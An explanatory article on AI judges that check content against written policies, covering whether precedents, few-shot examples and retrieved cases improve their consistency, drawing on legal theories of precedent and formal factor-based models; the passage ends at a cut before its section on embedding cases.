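# Precedents and worked examples alongside policy text for AI judges

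## Policy text, past cases and the judge that reads them

An AI judge is a language model that decides whether an item complies with a written policy. The item may be a social network post, a request to a chatbot, or another model's answer. Online platforms use AI judges to moderate content, and AI companies use them to train chatbots. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares two answers against a written principle, and developers use its choices to train the chatbot. A quirk in how the judge interprets a principle can therefore affect the chatbot's behavior.

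Some AI judges receive only the policy text. Others also receive past cases, which are earlier items with their verdicts, or examples that the policy writers created to show how a rule applies. Courts do something similar when they read a statute together with earlier rulings.

Content moderation classifiers used to learn from cases rather than policy text. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how platforms wrote guidelines for human annotators, the annotators labeled large numbers of items, and engineers trained a classifier on the labels. A language model can take the policy itself as its instructions, so a platform can change a rule by editing a paragraph. The drawback, according to Palla and colleagues, is a loss of redundancy. One annotator's misreading mostly averages out across thousands of labels, whereas a prompt has to convey the whole meaning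 of the policy by itself. Adding past cases to the prompt gives the model a little of the material that classifiers were trained on.

### What the judge receives and returns

The input contains the policy text, which is one or more clauses, and the target, which is the item being judged. If the target is a chatbot's answer, the judge usually sees the user's request as well. A final instruction specifies the format of the verdict.

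AI judges differ in what they are given and what they can return. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, gave their judges a single rule, a user's message and the answer to it. They asked for "Yes" or "No" on compliance and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no explanation. Palla and colleagues gave their judge a list of category names with a policy description for each, and their software restricted its output to one of those names. Other judges write a reason before the verdict. The output format matters because a judge that can return only "Yes" or "No" cannot report that a rule is irrelevant to the target.

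### An invented example: the hobbyist's padlock

In an invented case, a chatbot's policy contains the clause "no practical help with breaking into property". A user writes that they have taken up lock picking as a hobby and cannot open their practice padlock. The chatbot gives a friendly reply of about 300 words, explaining in numbered steps how to put tension on the cylinder and lift the pins one at a time. An AI judge has to decide whether this reply violates the clause.

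The deciding features are the facts that matter because of the clause's wording. Whether a person could carry out the steps matters because of the word "practical", and here a person could. The purpose of the steps matters because of the words "breaking into property", since they could be for opening a padlock on the user's own table or a door that someone else has locked.

Surface features are facts that the policy does not make relevant. In the reply about locks, they are the topic, the warm tone, the 300-word length and the numbering of the steps. A terse paragraph with the same instructions would deserve the same verdict, while a warm 300-word history of the pin tumbler lock would be harmless. Surface features can still mislead a judge because they often appear alongside the features that decide the verdict. Numbered lists, for instance, tend to contain instructions.

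The verdict is still open after sorting the facts this way. The clause could forbid helping with a break-in, which this user is not planning, or it could forbid teaching people how to break in, and the same technique opens many front doors. The policy also has no rule on whether to believe a user who claims a hobby. The padlock reply is therefore a borderline case, meaning that competent readers of the policy, or repeated runs of one judge, disagree about it.

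Better drafting can fix some cases but leaves problems in others. A revised rule might read "no step-by-step instructions for opening a lock without its key, unless the user owns the lock". The hobbyist's reply would then comply, provided the judge believes the hobbyist. But the rule would still bar instructions for a tenant shut out of a rented flat, who does not own the lock, and it would not cover advice on lifting a patio door off its track, which involves no lock.

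Drafters may also want some vagueness. He and colleagues give two reasons from the study of legislation. Broad wording lets people who prefer different meanings agree on one text, and it leaves room for circumstances nobody foresaw. Legal systems can tolerate this vagueness because agencies and courts later narrow the meaning. The training pipelines He and colleagues examined have no comparable body, so whichever model reads the clause narrows its meaning, usually without a record.

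They illustrate the point with Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator during a lockdown over a deadly virus, and that a couple who seemed not to know about the lockdown wanted to go down to the lobby. GPT-4 chose to close the doors and keep the elevator where it was. It counted infection as harm, acknowledged that confinement might be harm too, and gave infection more weight, although the law does not rank the two.

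### Worked examples, few-shot examples and retrieved precedents

Cases can narrow a clause where definitions fail, but the word "case" covers three kinds of material, which differ in who wrote them and when they are chosen.

| Case material | Who writes it | When the choice falls | Same for every target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | The policy's authors | While they draft the policy | Yes |
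| Few-shot examples | Whoever builds the prompt, often from labeled items | Before the judge goes into use | Yes |
| Retrieved precedents | Whoever decided the earlier case: a moderator, an appeals body or an AI judge | At the moment of judging, by a measure of similarity | No |

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, is a prominent policy with worked examples. It is written for the model that answers users, but anyone who grades those answers against it has to apply the same text. In an early version, OpenAI paired two exchanges about shoplifting. In the first, a list of effective shoplifting methods counts as a non-ideal response. In the second, the owner of a small store asks which methods to look out for, and the ideal response lists common ones, while a refusal is non-ideal. OpenAI explained that someone may misuse tips on deterrence,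 but that the human, not the model, would be at fault.

The two lists could contain nearly the same sentences, but the verdicts differ because of the user's stated purpose. A judge given this pair alongside the lock-picking clause would have grounds to clear the hobbyist's reply. The pair would still not show when a stated purpose is enough, since a thief can also claim to own a store.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it reorganized the guidance around five values so that models can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the update drops most of the style rules and that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A text built on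 values such as "care" leaves more to the reader's interpretation than a list of prohibitions does, so the examples matter more in applying it.

The new version does contain new examples, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of them have overdetermined answers and so do not teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. One illustration he quotes, though he does not single it out for this complaint, concerns a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise the point and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. Few people would dispute that. The illustration is less help if the user has told an AI agent to send the email immediately and ask no questions.

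Mowshowitz's complaint suggests testing any worked example by asking whether competent readers of the clause would have disagreed about the case before they saw the example. An easy example may prevent a gross misreading or show what a verdict should look like, but it doesn't clarify how the clause applies to borderline cases.

Few-shot examples are a small, fixed set of labeled cases included in the prompt for every target. Palla and colleagues show two moderation prompts, one with only the policy text and one that adds samples of violating and non-violating content. The model's weights are the same with both prompts. An engineer can assemble such samples without consulting the policy's writers, in which case the examples may reflect a reading of the policy that the writers never approved.

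In one experiment, Palla and colleagues expanded the policy descriptions in stages, adding facts and examples, and measured the accuracy of a GPT-4o-mini judge at each stage. Average accuracy rose as the text grew, though unevenly across categories. Because they added facts and examples together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the examples.

Retrieved precedents depend on the target. The system stores decided cases, each with its facts and usually its outcome. When the padlock reply arrives, a program scores the stored cases for similarity and places the closest few in the prompt. These might be a reply to a cyclist who had lost the key to a bicycle lock, which a moderator cleared, and a reply on opening a neighbor's shed, which a moderator flagged. The judge can therefore see different precedents for two items under the same policy, so anyone who audits a verdict has to know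 which precedents the judge saw as well as which policy was in force.

A hard case that starts as a dispute about one answer can become a policy clause or a worked example. Guo and Wolfe (2026) call OpenAI's Model Spec a living document that changes partly because the company finds new cases that need specification. Their paper, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describes a test suite for how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. Cases can also stay outside the prompt. Palla and colleagues recommend using libraries of difficult examples, such as satire or regional references, to test whether a policy prompt can handle them.

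### How far judges disagree on text alone

The case for adding precedents rests on the claim that judges disagree when given only the policy text. He et al. measured this disagreement using 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. They rephrased each rule as a requirement, so that "Please choose the response that most supports and encourages freedom", for example, became "Your response must support and encourage freedom". They then applied all 56 rules to 1,000 real exchanges between users and ChatGPT from WildChat, a public collection. The judges were five open-weight models: two from Alibaba's Qwen family, two from Google's Gemma family, and Meta's Llama 3.3. Each model always returned its most probable answer, so random sampling did not affect the results.

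On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The two rules with the most disagreement were "Your response must indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which split the panel in 86% of conversations, and a rule that the response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection from discrimination, which split it in 94%. A rule on respecting freedom of thought and expression was among the least divisive, but it still split the panel in 21% of conversations.

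A count of divided panels treats one dissenter the same as a near tie. He and colleagues therefore also used Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a set of outcomes is spread. For a yes-or-no verdict it is

D = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q),

where p is the share of judges who answer "yes" and q the share who answer "no", and a share of zero contributes nothing. Their scores run from 0 to 1, which corresponds to logarithms in base 2. Five judges can divide in three ways:

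- A 5–0 vote has shares of 1 and 0, so D = 0.
- A 4–1 vote has shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The two terms are 0.8 × 0.322 and 0.2 × 2.322, so D = 0.72.
- A 3–2 vote has shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The two terms are 0.6 × 0.737 and 0.4 × 1.322, so D = 0.97.

A vote with one dissenter scores three quarters as high as a 3–2 vote, the closest possible, and a second dissenter adds only 0.25. Over the 1,000 conversations, the equality rule averaged 0.81 and the rule about humanity's benefit averaged 0.75. Combined with the shares of divided panels, these averages imply that each rule produced a 3–2 vote in slightly more than half of the conversations.

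Five people each tossing a fair coin would get a split result 94% of the time, with an average entropy of 0.83, and the panel was about that divided on the equality rule. The "more than half" threshold takes much less disagreement to reach. If each of five judges independently departed from a common answer in one conversation out of eight, they would be divided about half the time. Fairly ordinary rates of individual deviation could therefore explain the division on most of the 20 rules, but not on the top two.

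Some of the disagreement probably comes from the set-up. Anthropic wrote its principles for choosing the better of two answers, which is easier than deciding whether a single answer meets an absolute standard. Many of the rules are also irrelevant to many of the conversations. A reply about a spreadsheet formula, for example, neither recognizes nor denies a right to equality. The judges can only answer "yes" or "no", so one that demands explicit recognition will answer "no" to nearly everything, while one that looks only for offenses will answer "yes". The judges were also mid-sized models (27 to 70 billion parameters), weaker than the best models of late 2026. Stronger judges may agree more often on conversations where the rule has a clear meaning, but greater ability alone does not settle whether silence counts as compliance.

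He and colleagues found a further sign that the missing information is how to read the rule. They asked each model to judge under a narrow, literal reading and under a broad one that followed the rule's purpose, then compared the results with its verdicts without either instruction. On average, all five models leaned toward the broad reading, by different amounts, but most leaned toward the narrow one for certain rules. A judge given no instructions on interpretation therefore still interprets the rules in some way. He and colleagues reduced the disagreement by rewriting rules and by prescribing a way to read them, and decided cases can also supply what the text leaves out.

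### Accuracy and consistency

Agreement between verdicts is useful only if the verdicts are good. Consistency is how often verdicts match each other across repeated runs of one judge, different judges, or similar cases. Accuracy is how often they match a reference answer, such as a ruling by the policy's authors or trained moderators.

An invented judge applies the clause on breaking into property by flagging every reply that mentions a lock. Of ten replies, five violate the clause by the authors' own ruling. Five replies mention locks, but only two of those are violations; the other three involve the padlock hobbyist, a locksmithing student and a museum guide. The three remaining violations explain how to get through windows and patio doors, and the judge passes them all. It is right on four replies out of ten. It would return the same ten verdicts on each of a hundred runs, and so would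 a second copy.

One model's steady verdicts under a rule prove little, because other models may still disagree. He and colleagues had Qwen2.5, one of the five models on their panel, apply the equality rule under twelve different instructions on how to read it. Its verdicts hardly changed, and the entropy across readings peaked at 0.03, among the lowest of all the rules. But the five models' verdicts on the same rule agreed little more than coin tosses would. The pattern was roughly reversed for the rule on freedom of thought, where the models agreed fairly well but Qwen2.5's entropy reached 0.39 when its way of reading changed.

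Disagreement among judges limits how accurate their verdicts can be. If every conversation has one right answer, a 3–2 vote contains at least two wrong verdicts and a 4–1 vote at least one. For the equality rule, at least 29% of all verdicts must therefore be wrong. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a unanimous panel can be wrong. He and colleagues had no reference verdicts to check the judgments against, and they acknowledge that more consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended.

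Prompts with nearly equal accuracy can still give inconsistent verdicts. Palla and colleagues worked with moderators at a large music platform to label 2,115 texts, mostly requests for playlists, and then varied only the style of the policy prompt. A version with altered punctuation reached an average accuracy of 78.90%, and a version with more concise phrasing reached 78.97%. But the two prompts produced different verdicts on some of the same texts, so a user's playlist request could be blocked under one and allowed under the other. With these accuracy figures, the prompts could disagree on anywhere from almost none of the texts to about 42% of them, depending on how often they err on the same ones.

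A change in how readily a judge flags items (its operating point) can also look like an improvement. Two judges that both flag everything, or both flag nothing, agree perfectly. If precedents make a panel more unanimous, the judges may have learned what the clause covers, or they may all have become stricter. Telling these apart requires reference answers for both violating and compliant items, and the reference answers for borderline cases are open to dispute. For the hobbyist's padlock, someone with authority over the policy has to decide the right answer before judges can be scored against it.

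## What case law adds to statutes, and what carries over to AI judges

When parties disagree about how a statute applies to a borderline case, a court decides, and later courts read the statute together with that ruling. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a lower court must follow a higher court's ruling on the same facts even if it thinks the higher court got the law wrong. Lawyers call the duty to follow past rulings stare decisis, Latin for "to stand by things decided."

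Grant Lamond's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains this duty by distinguishing two kinds of authority. A decision has theoretical authority if there is good reason to think it correct, for example because able judges heard full argument. It has practical authority if it helps to make the law what it is, whether or not it is correct. Common-law precedents have practical authority. A precedent that merely appears in an AI judge's prompt has theoretical authority at best, because nothing obliges the judge to follow it.

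### How a ruling binds later courts

A typical common-law judgment recounts the facts, identifies the disputed question of law, reasons about it, gives a ruling and names the winner. Later courts must follow only the ratio decidendi, or ratio, which is the ruling on the disputed question together with the facts it depends on. Most cases set no precedent, because the parties agree about the law and dispute only what happened.

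Judges seldom state the ratio explicitly, so later readers have to work out how general it is. In one British case, a woman fell ill after drinking from an opaque bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ginger beer could be described as a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, or a thing that could injure people if carelessly made, and the precedent covers a different range of cases under each description. A moderator's decision to flag a reply about opening a neighbor's shed raises the same problem, since the shed is a building, a piece of property and something with a lock on it.

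A later court can avoid a precedent by distinguishing it, that is, by pointing to a relevant difference in the facts and giving a narrower ruling. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a court has ruled that someone who received trust property without paying for it, through a trustee's breach of trust, must give it back. In a later case, the recipient has already used the property as security for a loan. The court may let her keep it if its ruling retains every condition of the earlier one, adds at least one more, and would still give the earlier result on the earlier facts. Even a low court may distinguish a ruling of the highest court in this way. Overruling is more drastic because it strips the precedent of its force on the ground that it was wrong. Only certain courts can overrule, and they usually require more than a simple mistake to do so.

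French law officially treats past decisions differently, because courts only apply the law and the legislature makes it. The law on civil wrongs rests on five short articles of the Civil Code, and a judgment that cites none of them is legally flawed. Lawyers nevertheless cite a vast body of earlier cases to the courts, which use them to reach decisions but leave them out of the written judgments. An AI judge works the same way if it sees precedents but has to justify its verdict from the policy text alone.

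Civil-law countries also have the doctrine of jurisprudence constante, which gives a long series of similar decisions nearly the force of stare decisis. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) suggests that the doctrine might be worth exploring for AI. One advantage is that a single mislabeled case would do little damage if only a run of similar verdicts counted.

### Levi and Schauer on following past decisions

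Levi (1949), in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning*, argued that precedents should work differently under a statute than in purely judge-made law. Courts restate a judge-made rule to fit each new case, so the rule changes as they apply it, whereas a statute's wording stays the same. Early decisions on a statute start from the examples its words ordinarily call to mind and gradually fill the gap the legislature left. Levi thought that once a decisive interpretation exists, courts should keep to it and leave any change to the legislature.

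Levi worried about courts that keep asking what the legislature meant. Such a court can escape any earlier case by declaring that the earlier court misread the legislature, which leaves it freer under a statute than under case law. Levi also feared that legislators would never revise a bad statute if they could count on the courts to reinterpret it. That fear matters less for AI policies, since a platform can rewrite a clause quickly. But an AI judge that reconsiders a clause's purpose for every target can justify departing from any precedent.

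Levi exempted constitutions because their general provisions express conflicting ideals in ambiguous words, so a court can always drop its own past readings and go back to the document. An amendment to correct a bad reading would nearly repeat the original words. Policies built on values such as "care", like OpenAI's reorganized Model Spec, resemble constitutions in this respect. Precedents under them may need revising more often than those under a clause about break-ins, and rewriting the text will help less.

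Frederick Schauer's article "Precedent" (1987) distinguishes following precedent from learning by experience. A judge who finds an old decision's reasoning persuasive would follow it without a doctrine of precedent, so the doctrine makes a difference only when she would have decided otherwise. Schauer also pointed out that a judge who knows others will follow today's decision has to ask whether she would accept the same outcome for a whole class of future cases. Because no two events are identical, something outside the earlier decision has to determine which differences to ignore.

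Fairness only partly explains why a judge should follow a decision they think mistaken. If the earlier decision was wrong, someone got a result they did not deserve, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that equal treatment does not require a court to repeat the mistake. Equal treatment is a stronger reason to follow precedent where the law allowed either outcome. For instance, legal systems differ on whether an innocent buyer of stolen goods may keep them. Once a court has chosen, it would be arbitrary to treat the next buyer differently.

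Replicability is a better argument than people's expectations for sometimes following mistaken decisions. Legal theorists use the term to mean that people who know the past decisions can predict the next one and plan around it. The argument from expectations is circular, because people are entitled to expect a court to follow its past decisions only if the court has a practice of doing so or some independent reason to.

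These arguments favor precedents most strongly in borderline cases. If competent readers could disagree about how the lock-picking clause applies to the hobbyist's padlock, flagging one hobbyist and clearing the next is unfair, whichever verdict is better. But if the stored verdict is a mistake, predictability is the only reason to repeat it, and predictability is worth little to users who cannot see the stored cases.

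Deciding a case can also be a bad way to make a rule. Schauer later worried that the dispute in front of a judge distorts the rule she makes from it. Sherwin disputes part of this criticism, and has argued elsewhere that comparing cases exposes a judge to a wider variety of facts than the dispute at hand. A policy team that drafts a clause after one embarrassing incident risks letting that incident distort the clause, and a varied set of past cases could help the team consider a wider variety of facts.

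### Whether analogy needs a rule

A precedent binds a court only if the new case is the same in every relevant respect. Many of the cases a retrieval system finds will be merely similar, and a judge who uses them is reasoning by analogy. In law, an analogy never binds, but it carries more weight the closer the cases are. For example, if people may lawfully consent to a tattoo, that is a strong reason to hold that they may also consent to a decorative branding.

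The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended this kind of reasoning in an influential 1993 article, and later broke it into five steps in *Analogical Reasoning* (2021). First, a source case has certain characteristics. Second, the new case shares some of them. Third, the law treats the source case in a certain way. Fourth, some principle explains that treatment, though it may emerge only while the judge compares the two cases. Fifth, the same principle covers the new case. Sunstein considers finding the principle the crucial and hardest step.

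Sunstein thinks it becomes manageable because the principle can stay shallow. In his Tanner Lectures, he asks how law is possible among people who sharply disagree about basic values. Much of his answer is that they can reach "incompletely theorized agreements" on particular cases. One member of a policy team may think that chatbots should share anything a library would, and another may want them to avoid giving even slight help with crime. Both can agree to flag the reply about the neighbor's shed because the user had no right to open it, without settling the deeper question.

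Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, two critics of this view, hold that analogy can't decide a case without a rule. Any two cases are alike in countless ways. Knives resemble guns if the issue is weapons and teaspoons if the issue is cutlery, so a resemblance settles nothing until someone states why it matters. That statement is a rule or principle, which a judge can apply directly to the new case. Without one, the judge is relying on intuition rather than on the precedent.

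In *Bad Beginnings*, Alexander accepts that earlier cases can justifiably constrain later ones to the extent that they lay down rules, but he objects to principles that judges extract from a whole line of cases. If some of those decisions were wrong, a principle that fits all of them will be wrong too, and it is hard to see why a court should follow it instead of deciding the new case on its merits.

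Critics of the rule-based view answer that it does not fit what courts do. Stevens (2016), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, rejects rule-based theories as untenable. Such theories have trouble explaining distinguishing, in which a lower court narrows a higher court's ruling because it finds a good enough difference between the cases. People do not normally treat rules that way. On flawed principles, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common view that a principle can carry some weight if it makes sense of the existing cases and is close to the correct one. Sunstein's own defense is that people often trust their judgment of a concrete case more than any theory meant to explain it.

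Alexander and Sherwin are right that cases have to resemble each other in a relevant respect, but that doesn't mean the judge needs a finished rule. A list of relevant facts, with a record of which ones prevailed over which, can also constrain later decisions, and two formal models show how.

### The result model and the reason model

*Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) describes both models in terms of factors. A factor is a feature relevant to the decision that favors one outcome or the other. A decided case has three parts: the set of factors present, X; the reason the decision-maker gave, R, which consists of factors favoring the winning side; and the outcome, s.

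The result model ignores R. A precedent with factors X and outcome s binds the judge in a new case with factors Y if

Xₛ ⊆ Yₛ and Yₒ ⊆ Xₒ.

The subscript s marks the factors that favor outcome s, the subscript o marks those that favor the opposite outcome, and ⊆ means "is contained in". The new case must have every factor that favored the winning side in the precedent, and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. It is then at least as strong a case for the same outcome.

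The reason model, which the philosopher John Horty developed from an idea of Lamond's, also uses R. In deciding the case, the earlier decision-maker treated R as outweighing all the opposing factors in it. Formally, the precedent ranks a set U below a set V of factors favoring s whenever U ⊆ Xₒ and R ⊆ V. A later judge may choose any outcome they can support with a reason consistent with the existing rankings. If only one outcome has such a reason, the judge must choose it.

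An invented precedent under the clause on breaking into property shows where the models differ. A member of a lock-picking club asks, as an exercise, how to open the padlock on a neighbor's shed, and the chatbot explains it step by step. Two factors favor a violation, "another person's lock" and "step-by-step detail", and one favors compliance, "hobby setting". The moderator rules that the reply is a violation because the lock belongs to someone else.

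Another club member then asks about a colleague's locker, and the chatbot describes a technique without giving steps. The factor "another person's lock" counts against the reply, and "hobby setting" counts in its favor. Under the result model, the precedent does not bind, because the new reply lacks step-by-step detail and the case against it is therefore weaker than in the precedent. Under the reason model, the precedent does bind, because the moderator ranked "another person's lock" above "hobby setting", and a judge who cleared the new reply because of its hobby setting would reverse that ranking.

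Suppose the technique also appears in the lock maker's public manual. This adds "publicly available" as a factor favoring compliance, and the judge can rule either way under both models. The result model does not bind because the detail is still missing and there is a new opposing factor. The reason model does not bind because the moderator never weighed "another person's lock" against public availability. A judge who clears the reply must still cite the new factor, because the moderator already decided that "hobby setting" alone does not outweigh "another person's lock".

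| Factors for a violation | Factors for compliance | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's lock, step-by-step detail | Hobby setting | Must flag | Must flag |
| Another person's lock | Hobby setting | Free to choose | Must flag |
| Another person's lock | Hobby setting, publicly available | Free to choose | Free to choose |
| Another person's lock, step-by-step detail | Hobby setting, publicly available | Free to choose | Free to choose |
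| Step-by-step detail | Hobby setting | Free to choose | Free to choose |

The last row covers the hobbyist with a practice padlock. The precedent leaves that case open under either model, even if the two replies look very similar.

If the judge clears the locker reply because the technique is public, that decision also becomes a precedent. It ranks "publicly available" above "another person's lock", which gives later judges more guidance. Distinguishing a precedent always adds rankings in this way, whereas overruling one removes them. Horty (2025), in *Supporting the Reason Model*, counts this clear difference as an advantage of the model.

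Under the reason model, a precedent's effect depends heavily on which reason the moderator wrote down. A later judge may suspect that the steps mattered too, and reread the precedent as resting on "another person's lock" and "step-by-step detail" together. The precedent would then no longer cover the version of the locker case without the manual. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation and gives a real example. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disliked an old doctrine that spared employers from liability when one employee injured another, so it reread the precedents as covering only employees engaged in the same activity.

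Mullins proves that if judges may do this to every stored case, the reason model imposes exactly the same constraints as the result model, so the stated reasons no longer add anything. Horty regards the move as overruling in disguise, while Mullins regards it as a milder form of overruling because the judge must still respect the earlier facts and outcome.

A judge could reach the same result by counting the absence of steps as a factor for compliance. Mullins advises against always doing this. A summary that mentions no steps may be incomplete. An absence can also be neutral. In a trade-secrets case, for example, bribing a rival's employee counts against the defendant, but a defendant who bribed nobody gets no credit for it. Stored moderation cases are often short, so the same caution applies to them.

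Facts that come in degrees, such as how detailed instructions are, pose a further problem. When Horty first extended the reason model to such facts, it became equivalent to the result model, which he fixed in *Modifying the reason model* (2020). *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto 2022) extends the reason model to collections whose precedents conflict with one another.

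### Statutory illustrations and Meta's Oversight Board

Worked examples in an AI policy are closer to the illustrations in the Indian Penal Code of 1860 than to court decisions, which come from people who did not write the statute. The code's original drafters, led by Thomas Babington Macaulay, attached short illustrations to many sections. In one illustration of theft, A cuts down a tree on Z's land, intending to take it dishonestly and without Z's consent, and commits theft as soon as the tree is severed. In another, A takes a ring that was lying on the high road in nobody's possession, which is not theft, though it may be a different offense. Someone who had read only the definition of theft could easily dispute either point.

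Macaulay's commission compared the illustrations to decided cases, except that lawmakers had decided them. It said they added nothing to the law because the sections already stated it in full. Courts have still taken them seriously. In 1916 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for British colonies, held that similar illustrations in an evidence law were relevant and valuable for reading the text, and that a court should reject one as inconsistent with its section only in a very special case. The code that replaced the Penal Code in July 2024 still has illustrations.

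A policy team could adopt the same arrangement, in which the clause is the rule and a judge presumes that the worked examples apply it correctly. Many policies don't specify which prevails when a clause and its example conflict, so an AI judge that sees a conflict has to guess.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, is the nearest parallel to an AI judge that follows earlier rulings under a policy someone else wrote. Its charter gives earlier decisions "precedential value" and treats them as "highly persuasive" when the facts, the applicable policies or other factors are substantially similar (Oversight Board, 2023). Earlier decisions therefore carry more weight than an AI judge usually gives an advisory precedent, but less than they would under stare decisis.

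Meta must carry out the Board's decision on the post in question unless doing so could break the law. For identical content with parallel context that remains on its services, Meta promises only to analyze whether applying the decision is technically and operationally feasible.

Scholars disagree about how far the Board resembles a court. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes its case decisions as binding on Meta. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* says they look like court rulings but "technically bind no one", because the Board has no formal legal authority and exists only as long as Meta wants it to. The two descriptions are compatible because Meta's commitment comes from the charter, not from a state. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* warns that comparisons with domestic courts wrongly assume a stable legal system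 with checks and enforcement powers.

The Board still has many more of a court's procedures than an AI judge does. It looks for cases with the greatest potential to guide future decisions. Both the person who posted the content and the person who reported it can submit written statements. The panel explains its decision in plain language, may include the reasons of members who disagreed, and publishes the result in a database. Before publication, a majority of the full Board can send the case to a new panel.

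### Proposals to govern AI by cases

Some researchers want to build a body of precedents for AI deliberately, instead of waiting for disputes. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) started with 33 requests for legal advice, many of them from a Reddit forum, and held six workshops with 20 legal experts. The experts considered five ways a chatbot might respond: a warning about a content violation, a refusal, a general answer, a specific answer or a follow-up question. They discussed which facts made each response appropriate.

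One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sold its users' data. The experts wanted to know where the company operated, whether children played the games, what kind of data it collected, what its terms of service said and whether its advertisers collected data too. Feng and colleagues then had GPT-4 write versions of the question that varied each of these details. In one version the advertisers collected nothing, in another they collected data separately, and in a third they shared it with the company. The researchers planned to have members of the public correct the variations and rate how appropriate and how harmful each response would be.

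The experts' dimensions are close to the factors in the formal models, and varying one at a time is a good way to find which ones change the verdict. But the ratings record only what people thought of a response, not why, so the repository would have facts and outcomes but no equivalent of R unless someone also collected the raters' reasons.

The University of Washington team says on its project website that the cases supplement written principles rather than replace them. It argues that people affected by an AI system should help decide the precedents, because a policy built on precedents is only as legitimate as the precedents themselves. The team left open which cases to retrieve for a new question and how to turn past judgments into a response. A related method, Case Law Grounding, does apply retrieved precedents to new decisions.

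Caputo takes the comparison further and argues that the study of how judges should decide cases has the same basic structure as AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human values. Caputo treats training data as the model's precedent and its answer as "a kind of holding", or ruling. Caputo also pairs Constitutional AI with the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's search for the principles that best justify past decisions as a whole, and case-based methods with Sunstein's account of analogy.

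Training data resembles precedent only loosely. It shapes a model's output statistically, and nobody decided that a particular web page should settle later cases. The comparison fits an AI judge with a store of rulings better, because someone did decide those. Caputo also points out that a precedent can serve as a rule, through its holding, or as an example, through its facts, and that the line between these uses is hard to draw, which matters for any such store.

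### Where the comparison with courts fails

A stored moderation case often consists of a text and a label such as "violation", with no reason given. The reason model cannot use such a case, and the result model can use it only after someone has listed the factors and decided which outcome each one favors. Courts also get little from an unexplained outcome. Lamond (2006), in *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, observes that an earlier case has no analogical weight if the court thinks it lacks a convincing rationale.

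A bare label also doesn't show whether the moderator was interpreting the policy or judging the facts. A court's precedents settle disputes about the law, but a moderator may have flagged a reply to a self-described locksmith only because the story sounded false. If that verdict were stored as a precedent, it would seem to show that the policy forbids helping locksmiths.

Asking an AI judge to write its own reasons only partly solves the problem. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of 20 model set-ups acting as legal judges, noted that the name a model gave as its answer occasionally seemed to contradict the reasoning before it. If a store keeps both the answer and the reasoning in such a case, later judges will see a ruling whose stated reason supports the other side.

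A store of cases also has no hierarchy unless its operator builds one. In the courts, the weight of a statement depends on who wrote it, and a higher court can correct a lower one. A prompt can present a hurried moderator's verdict, an appeals body's considered ruling and another model's output in the same format. If an AI judge's own verdicts go into the store, its errors can become precedents for its later verdicts. An operator can reduce these problems by labeling the source of each case and restricting who can add or remove cases. The AI judge may still give a case's source less weight than a court would.

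In court, each side looks for helpful precedents and attacks the other side's, so if the judge misses a relevant difference, a lawyer will probably point it out. The parties also bring evidence. An AI judge has no parties arguing before it, and usually sees only the target and whatever the retrieval system supplied, which may all support the same verdict. It cannot find out whether the hobbyist owns the padlock, which is the fact that distinguishes this case from the one about the neighbor's shed.

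Developers could have two models argue opposite sides. This would help judges catch differences they might otherwise miss, but it would add a new source of error, since judges may respond to how well a model argues. According to earlier research cited in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, a model's size and its use of step-by-step reasoning both affect how easily arguments sway it.

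The system differs most from legal practice in how it finds precedents. A lawyer searches for cases that raise the same legal issue, whereas a retrieval program commonly compares embeddings. These are lists of numbers that a model computes so that related texts get similar numbers. The resulting score mixes topic, wording and meaning, and does not reflect which similarities the policy makes relevant. Alexander and Sherwin object to this kind of resemblance, which comes with no stated reason why it matters.

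The hobbyist's padlock reply and the reply about the neighbor's shed would probably get a high similarity score, since both discuss clubs or hobbies, padlocks and pins. But they differ in whose lock it is, and the earlier ruling was based on that. Advice on lifting a stranger's patio door off its track matches the shed reply on ownership but shares hardly any of its vocabulary. An AI judge may be able to work out the relevant principle from the retrieved cases, but it cannot apply a precedent that was left out of the prompt because its similarity score was too low.

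## From stored cases to a verdict

A system that retrieves precedents has to convert the stored cases into a form a program can compare, rank them by similarity to the new case, decide which of the closest few apply, and combine their outcomes into one verdict. Designs differ most in the last two steps, where a language model may weigh the cases without fixed rules, may only identify which ones apply, or may not be used at all.

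### Representing and embedding a case

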